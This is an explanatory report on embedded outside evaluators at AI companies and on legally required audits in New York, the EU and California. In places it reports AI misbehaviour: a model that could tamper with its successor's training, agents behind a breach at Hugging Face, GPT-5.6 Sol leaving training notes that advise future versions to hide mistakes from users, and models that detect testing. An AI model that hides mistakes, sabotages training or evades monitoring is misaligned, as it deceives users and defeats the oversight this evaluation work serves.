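In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models, after several researchers had left the company and voiced fears about the technology. He pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise for his company and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

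Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, explains why evaluators wanted to be inside. Until recently they mostly tested the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model before its release. Apollo gave three reasons why this is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
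- Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses AI agents.
- Models can tell when someone is testing them.

The Hugging Face breach supports the first reason and perhaps the second, because better monitoring might have stopped the agents sooner.

Anthropic moved first, choosing embedded evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Their job was to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would cover the cost itself "given the importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from governments. It also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

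Faculty therefore depends on Anthropic for its fee, and Accenture already had business ties to the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator in this position has to ask whether an unfavourable report would make its business "dry up". The pooled funding that Anthropic prefers is close to the system that produced more truthful audits in Gujarat, but a developer that wants it could start by paying into a fund it doesn't control.

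Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR kept reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and published reviews on 20 October and 5 November, the second on the use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) credited the November review with raising concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

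President Trump presented the White House accord to technology executives at the end of September. He called the one-page document "morally binding", and it carries no legal penalties. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump also praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing".

When OpenAI later announced its embedded evaluators, it cited the accord and summarised its commitment under it as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could keep that promise by letting an outsider check one control for a week. Altman's promise of employee-like access was much more demanding.

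### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni worried that this fear would lead the company to cut corners on safety.

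OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them and would announce the details within weeks, which it did. It also pointed to its existing work with METR and Redwood.

The two accounts overlap, because an employee who tells an evaluator something confidential may be both helping a safety assessment and breaking a company rule. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees accessed and shared, and on what permission they had. Outsiders don't know these details, and OpenAI could hardly publish them if the information was as sensitive as it says.

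*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of this approach. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so this is not a neutral view. Still, embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, and employees may say less if they believe such conversations could get them fired, even if OpenAI dismissed the three for entirely different reasons.

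### A 61-page report for OpenAI and a summary for everyone else

On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot they ran from 21 July to 11 August. It overlapped with the aftermath of the breach but had a different purpose. Each organisation sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and the two found several new ones.

*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the terms of the researchers' access. They had what they called "a deep level of access" to OpenAI's internal code and documents, and could speak to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's computers, which "never left the premises".

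OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

Keeping most of the 61 pages private was sensible, since they described gaps in a monitoring system. The ban on revealing redactions is much harder to justify. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings about how quickly staff respond to alerts" would do little to help an attacker, and readers would know from it that the summary was incomplete. For the Frontier Risk Report a few months earlier, METR could at least say when a missing passage mattered to its conclusions.

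OpenAI told the researchers that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not checked the repairs. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while it was still growing, and OpenAI had changed it by the time the summary came out, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI said the findings had helped it to strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system. If so, the pilot made the public somewhat safer, but the public cannot confirm this.

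### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". Apollo Research, METR and Transluce were familiar evaluators. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has already found such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide mistakes from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

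METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

The table compares the terms. Some assessors published more detail than others, and a dash marks a point that the main accounts of an agreement do not cover.

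| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, training data, reasoning traces and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
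| Payment | – | None, under METR's own rules | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | – | – | Yes | – |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Right to reveal redactions | May explain how they affect its conclusions | – | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | – |
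| Unreleased models | Included | Included, as training checkpoints | Included, but it may not publish results about them | Included, as models in training |
| Appeal | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | OpenAI's general dispute procedure | To OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee | OpenAI's general dispute procedure |

The biggest improvement on the summer pilot is the right to discuss redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers how the removal affects their ability to judge it. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it looks bad for the company. It can still withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property or because sharing is technically infeasible.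 These grounds are broad, and OpenAI decides when they apply.

Transluce can go further in reporting on its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises that Transluce will report publicly which access it asked for, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That should help readers a great deal, because a list of refused requests is easier to evaluate than a vague complaint about limited access. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are ordinary checks for anyone handling secrets.

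Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. This improves on the sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, which gave testers no way to appeal, but every level of the procedure is still inside OpenAI or the foundation.

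Under its agreement for the largest training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the agreed access, without having to work from OpenAI's list of questions. This is a useful freedom that the August investigation lacked. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

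Goodfire's role is the least like an independent evaluation. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help find faults. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that quotes many of the terms, compares this to contract work. It also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company doing engineering for a developer, paid or unpaid, is closer to a supplier than to an auditor.

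### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Formal conversations are put on record.

Apollo may publish what an employee tells it in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

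Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off monitoring for one group of agents for two weeks in October. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding on its own authority. If the records lay outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the story, perhaps adding that a second monitor was running throughout. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

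There is a fair argument for the rule, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a developer should have the chance to correct mistakes before publication. Financial auditors also look for evidence beyond what an employee tells them. But the person who most needs an auditor is often the only witness, and the rule lets the company decide whether that person's account reaches the public. OpenAI also learns what staff have told Apollo. After the October dismissals, an employee could reasonably hesitate to say anything that Apollo would have to confirm with the company.

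NPR reported that OpenAI answered some of this criticism by saying that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving statements about things they have learned informally. The usefulness of these measures will largely depend on how often OpenAI agrees and how long it takes.

### Results about models that never go on sale

Transluce will have access to at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it may publish results only about released models. The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

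If Transluce finds that the internal tests miss deception in a released model, the public will be able to read about it, subject to redactions. If it finds the same failure only in an internal model, OpenAI's executives and the committee will know, but the public will not. The committee could press the company to act, but outsiders may never learn whether it did.

OpenAI's reason is understandable, because test results reveal how strong its next products may be. Its sample contract terms from 2025 contained a similar restriction. But the Hugging Face breach came mostly from an internal model, and a rule like this would keep findings about such a model secret even after it had harmed an outside organisation. As a compromise, OpenAI could let Transluce publish conclusions about how well the tests work on internal models, without naming a model or giving scores.

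### "Employee-like access"

Many AI safety researchers objected that the November agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

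An employee who worries about a training method can ask a colleague in another team, read an old discussion of it and follow up on whatever looks odd, but an assessor limited to the models, dates and people listed in an agreement has to know in advance what to ask for. That is a serious handicap in finding problems the company itself has missed. Transluce agrees with the critics on this, and has said that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

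Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, because reading test results requires less access than studying a training run. But the differences make it hard to tell whether a limit is there for technical reasons or because that was all the assessor managed to negotiate.

Mowshowitz was more favourable and welcomed the choice of credible partners, given that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. But he concluded in his post that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment of 12 September, and noted that OpenAI mentioned the White House accord but not that commitment. He hoped the pilot was a step towards keeping it.

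The companies' main worry is leaks. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. The fear is realistic, because METR assesses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, sometimes in the same month, and its staff will remember what they read at one company when they work at another. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

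OpenAI's rules already deal with part of the risk of leaks. Assessors work on the company's premises and equipment, so files should not leave the building, and its protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. These protections make the risk a weaker reason for refusing to show an assessor the records of a safety decision, though it is still a good reason to let only a few people see the design of a new model.

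Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its plans with Transluce give that expectation some support, since the two intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

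### Apollo's complaint

The most public complaint about the agreements came within three weeks, in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had committed to. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Meinke as writing that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had earlier said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

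Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

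Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit lies. The two statements may describe the same terms. OpenAI's announcement set out access for the first of two stages. Chen may see the largest training run as a generous start, while Meinke may be comparing it with everything Apollo has to judge. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate.

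Limited access weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. If Apollo finds that one training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, the claim that training did not encourage subversion is false, and Apollo needs no further access to show it. If it finds no such problem, it can say only that this run looked clean, because other runs or stages of training might not. Checking the claim about models' behaviour during internal use also requires records of that use. Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient in a memo and expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

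Apollo could at least complain openly while it was working, which METR had no right to do during its GPT-4 pilot. Because Apollo could explain the limits of its work, the public has had an early warning that a reassuring result may not mean much.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and one covering tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess, and neither has a publication date. OpenAI can keep training and releasing models whatever Apollo concludes.

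## Audits required by law, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI let Apollo and the other assessors in voluntarily, but the law requires some companies to be audited. New York City employers that use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, and the largest online platforms in the European Union must publish yearly audits of how well they follow EU rules. Lawmakers have been more hesitant to require audits of the most capable AI models. By December 2026 California had passed rules on who may audit an AI system, but it still did not require the leading developers to hire an auditor.

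### Hiring software in New York City

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to score or rank candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer, or the company that sells the tool, picks the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the seller or have a direct financial interest in either.

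The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women, then divides each share by that of the group with the highest share. If white men have the highest share, at 50 per cent, and the tool selects 30 per cent of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer may post a ratio of 0.6 on its website and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a claim under other laws.

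Few employers posted audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so outsiders cannot tell which employers need no audit and which are ignoring the law.

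An employer with bad figures also has a reason not to publish them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so the total can grow, but only if the city notices. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 immediately gives every rejected applicant evidence.

The city rarely detected non-compliance. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the law's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants rarely know that a program ranked them.

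The law would be easier to enforce if employers had to register the tools they use, as drug companies register clinical trials. Anyone could then compare the register with the published audits and see which tools had none.

### The largest online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, avoids this problem. Its audit rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of them, so anyone can check which companies must produce an audit report.

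Each company on the list must pay for an audit, at least once a year, of whether it meets its duties under the Act. Those duties include removing illegal content after a valid notice, explaining its recommendation systems and assessing the risks its service creates for society. The company picks the auditor, but under more restrictions than a New York employer. The audit firm may not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The company may not make the fee depend on the result, and it must give auditors access to its premises and all relevant data.

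The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. It must publish the audit report, its response and its own risk assessment within three months of receiving the report.

The company may remove confidential information from the public version, along with details that could weaken its security, threaten public safety or harm users, but regulators receive the full version and the reasons for each removal. No authority checked whether the redactions to METR and Redwood's summary of their pilot at OpenAI were justified.

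Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with Ernst & Young auditing both Google and Meta, and KPMG auditing TikTok. These firms had plenty of experience with company records and internal controls, but less guidance for judging whether a platform had done enough, because the Act uses words such as "timely" and "diligent" without giving figures. The Commission's rules on audits tell companies to supply the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so a positive opinion may partly mean that a platform met a target it had chosen. Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left out some of the most disputed questions.

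*Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessment Reports* (2025), by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and a coalition of civil society groups, examined the risk assessments that platforms published alongside the audits. It found that platforms gave little data on whether their safeguards worked and little evidence that they had consulted outsiders. The platforms also wrote more about what users post than about how their own designs spread it. These groups want stricter enforcement, so they were likely to be critical, but anyone can check the reports for the missing data. An auditor can truthfully confirm that a company assessed its risks without readers learning whether the company reduced any of them.

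The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X over its paid blue ticks, its archive of adverts and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, before any company had published an audit. The case shows that the regulator can act on its own findings, but it is not evidence that the audits helped.

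Even so, under the Act a company cannot quietly withdraw from an audit, and an unfavourable opinion becomes public along with the company's response. Evaluators of AI models still have to negotiate both terms.

### What Europe asks of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require outside evaluators. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

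Companies that signed the safety chapter promise that qualified independent evaluators will test each model for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. There are two exceptions:

- **A similar model.** The company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- **No suitable evaluator.** The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

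The second exception was reasonable in a field with a few dozen organisations, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow and lets them judge who is qualified. As a check, a developer that uses no outside evaluator must explain why to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code's guideline on time, at least 20 business days for most tests, is similar to AEF-1's. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra, but that alone does not prove a breach, because the Code allows exceptions and applies to a company's whole evaluation effort.

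The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after it goes on sale, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts because of their tests or what they publish. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would increase the danger.

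This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, and it includes the promise about accounts that American companies have been slow to make. The 30-day limit is much better for evaluators than OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, which set no deadline for approval. But the company sets the criteria for who gets this access. The protection is written for tests of models already on the market, so an evaluator who sees an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement cannot safely rely on it.

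Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, with any reports from outside evaluators attached as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information. What readers learn before a release therefore still depends largely on the evaluator's contract.

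Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to do this and may ask for access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

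Here a public authority picks the evaluator, and the developer cannot set the terms. But the Commission does not have to publish the evaluation, and its confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Commission also decides whether to investigate a model, so a model could stay on sale for years without being evaluated.

### How audits dropped out of American laws

California's lawmakers tried twice to make developers of the most capable models hire auditors. *SB 1047*, a bill passed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit from January 2026. Developers would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as the model was available. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

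The next attempt was SB 53, in 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version that required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers then removed the requirement and other provisions "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the same committee. Newsom signed the remaining bill that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

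| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit required | No | No |
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar documents |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

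SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. The disclosures still let journalists and customers compare companies, and a developer that falsely claimed an outside evaluation would risk a fine.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also covers models that customers never see. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law keeps these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. State officials may know more about the dangers of an internal model than readers of Transluce's reports do, but they rely on the company's own account, which the law does not require anyone to check.

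California has been more willing to require audits when children use the product. A 2026 law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### California's two auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that cover auditors rather than developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for them. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), based on their expertise in assessing AI risks.

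Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a company to hire an auditor, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News for *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the public "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Under the text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers need not engage an IVO or undergo an audit to do business in the state. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described it as a voluntary framework.

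AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not take on such an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not review its own earlier work. It may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant senior or hands-on role at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not negotiate for a job with the company until they have finished. Some of these rules go beyond AEF-1, which mostly requires only disclosure.

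The company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor. An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Lawmakers also weakened one of the independence rules. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final text bars it only during the audit. This could encourage auditors who want to work for the company to write favorable reports.

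### What Californians would learn from an audit

Suppose an AI developer hires a registered auditor to check whether it follows its published safety framework. The auditor finds that the company skipped two of the tests it had promised, and the company won't share the records of a third. AB 1405 requires the auditor to include all this in its report to the developer and to suggest fixes.

The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, but the law does not require the auditor or the developer to publish the report or send it to the state. The developer could withhold the report, hire a different auditor the next year, and publish only the second report if that audit went well. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might limit what the developer could claim, but readers would have no way of knowing that the first report existed.

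IVOs have to report more, though mostly about themselves. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its standards and methods and describes changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report need not include findings about any AI model. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security details, but in any published version it must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This redaction rule is better than those in most contracts with AI developers.

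AB 1405 also protects employees of audit firms who report to state officials, but only if they report that the auditor itself broke the law. An employee who reported that a developer was hiding a dangerous fault would have to rely on other protections. Earlier drafts would have prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final law omits this rule, so what an auditor may reveal depends on the contract it negotiates with the developer.

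Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to answer or correct the problem. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or poor cybersecurity. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board and can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards.

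The Business Software Alliance (2025), the software industry's trade body, opposed AB 1405 the year before it passed. But CNBC reported that Anthropic supported both bills in August 2026 and that OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. These leading AI companies had good reason to support the bills, which may make their voluntary audits more credible and impose no duty on developers that choose not to be audited.

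Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) nine days after the laws. It directed the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor register by 1 December 2027, both well before the legal deadlines. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029. Newsom also asked for advice on whether to require large developers to accept IVOs inside their offices.

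### The liability shield that California removed

SB 813 changed greatly after the March 2025 version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under that version, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers would have gained civil immunity for harm caused by their certified models.

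Lawmakers also considered a weaker protection for developers. One version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts hearing claims for injury or property damage to presume that the developer took reasonable care if the model was certified when the injury happened. The injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this too. The final law provides only that an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

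The main argument for a shield is that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something. An audit costs money and may produce a document listing the company's faults, which an injured person's lawyers can later demand in court, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against one. A shield would reverse that advice and might bring in developers that would not otherwise accept an auditor.

Supporters can also argue that nobody knows what reasonable care means for a new kind of AI system. A jury would have to decide after an accident, with hindsight and competing expert witnesses. A licensed body could set out in advance which tests a careful developer runs, and a company that had passed them would know its legal position. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which lets companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards use that as a defence when sued over a data breach.

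The objections are stronger, at least for a shield as broad as the one SB 813 first proposed. An injured person has no say in choosing the certifier, and the developer could choose whichever one is easiest to satisfy, as European makers of medical devices can.

Lawsuits also make facts public. Much of what the public knows about TÜV Rheinland's work at the implant maker PIP, including that its auditors had checked the purchasing department, comes from French courts that examined its inspections. A law that ended such cases early because the product had a certificate would have kept those details hidden. Even a presumption of reasonable care, which is weaker than immunity, can be hard to overcome because the evidence needed is mostly in the developer's files.

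American law does give makers of some high-risk medical devices strong protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a high-risk device that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has specifically approved. The Court noted that the agency spends about 1,200 hours on each application. By comparison, PIP's notified body approved its design file in 19 days. The FDA is also a public regulator, and the manufacturer could not have gone to a more lenient one.

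California's final wording is close to the ordinary rule in American injury cases, where following a safety regulation is evidence of care but is not conclusive. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm analysis, finds the wording unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer. If the audit in the earlier example had found two skipped tests and the company had ignored the finding, the report would be relevant to a lawsuit by anyone those tests might have protected. That seems fair, although it again gives a cautious lawyer a reason not to ask for an audit.

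A liability shield would be easier to justify if a public body assigned the verifier and published its main findings. The developer could not then choose the verifier most likely to certify it, and the public would get some information in exchange for weaker rights in court. SB 813 never included this arrangement.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Congress

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs) in several places. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep them happy. A government can revoke a careless evaluator's licence, but the evaluator still depends on the company for revenue as long as the company pays it.

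So far, Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs. A 2026 law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to assess whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to a PolicyRisk summary. The law took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). It does not license anyone or create an audit duty or liability shield. CNBC also counts Connecticut among the states that have taken steps towards IVOs.

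In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Fathom helped to draft the bill, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) are a key part of it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told one of the sponsors that the company supported that part, and wrote that it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationwide. One national rule would be simpler for developers than several state laws, and would also protect people in states that never pass their own.

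The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won both houses in November and want to act on AI, but that it is still unclear how. They thought states might move faster.

Dario Amodei proposed a tougher federal law that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials could therefore act on an outside evaluator's report before the next model existed. The public would still depend on what the law required the evaluator or the government to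 disclose.

### California's advice to itself

Newsom's experts responded to the executive order in November 2026. Their recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing while a company trains, develops and sells its models. The state would write the basic safety standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into tests, have enough access to carry them out and give regulators their unredacted findings.

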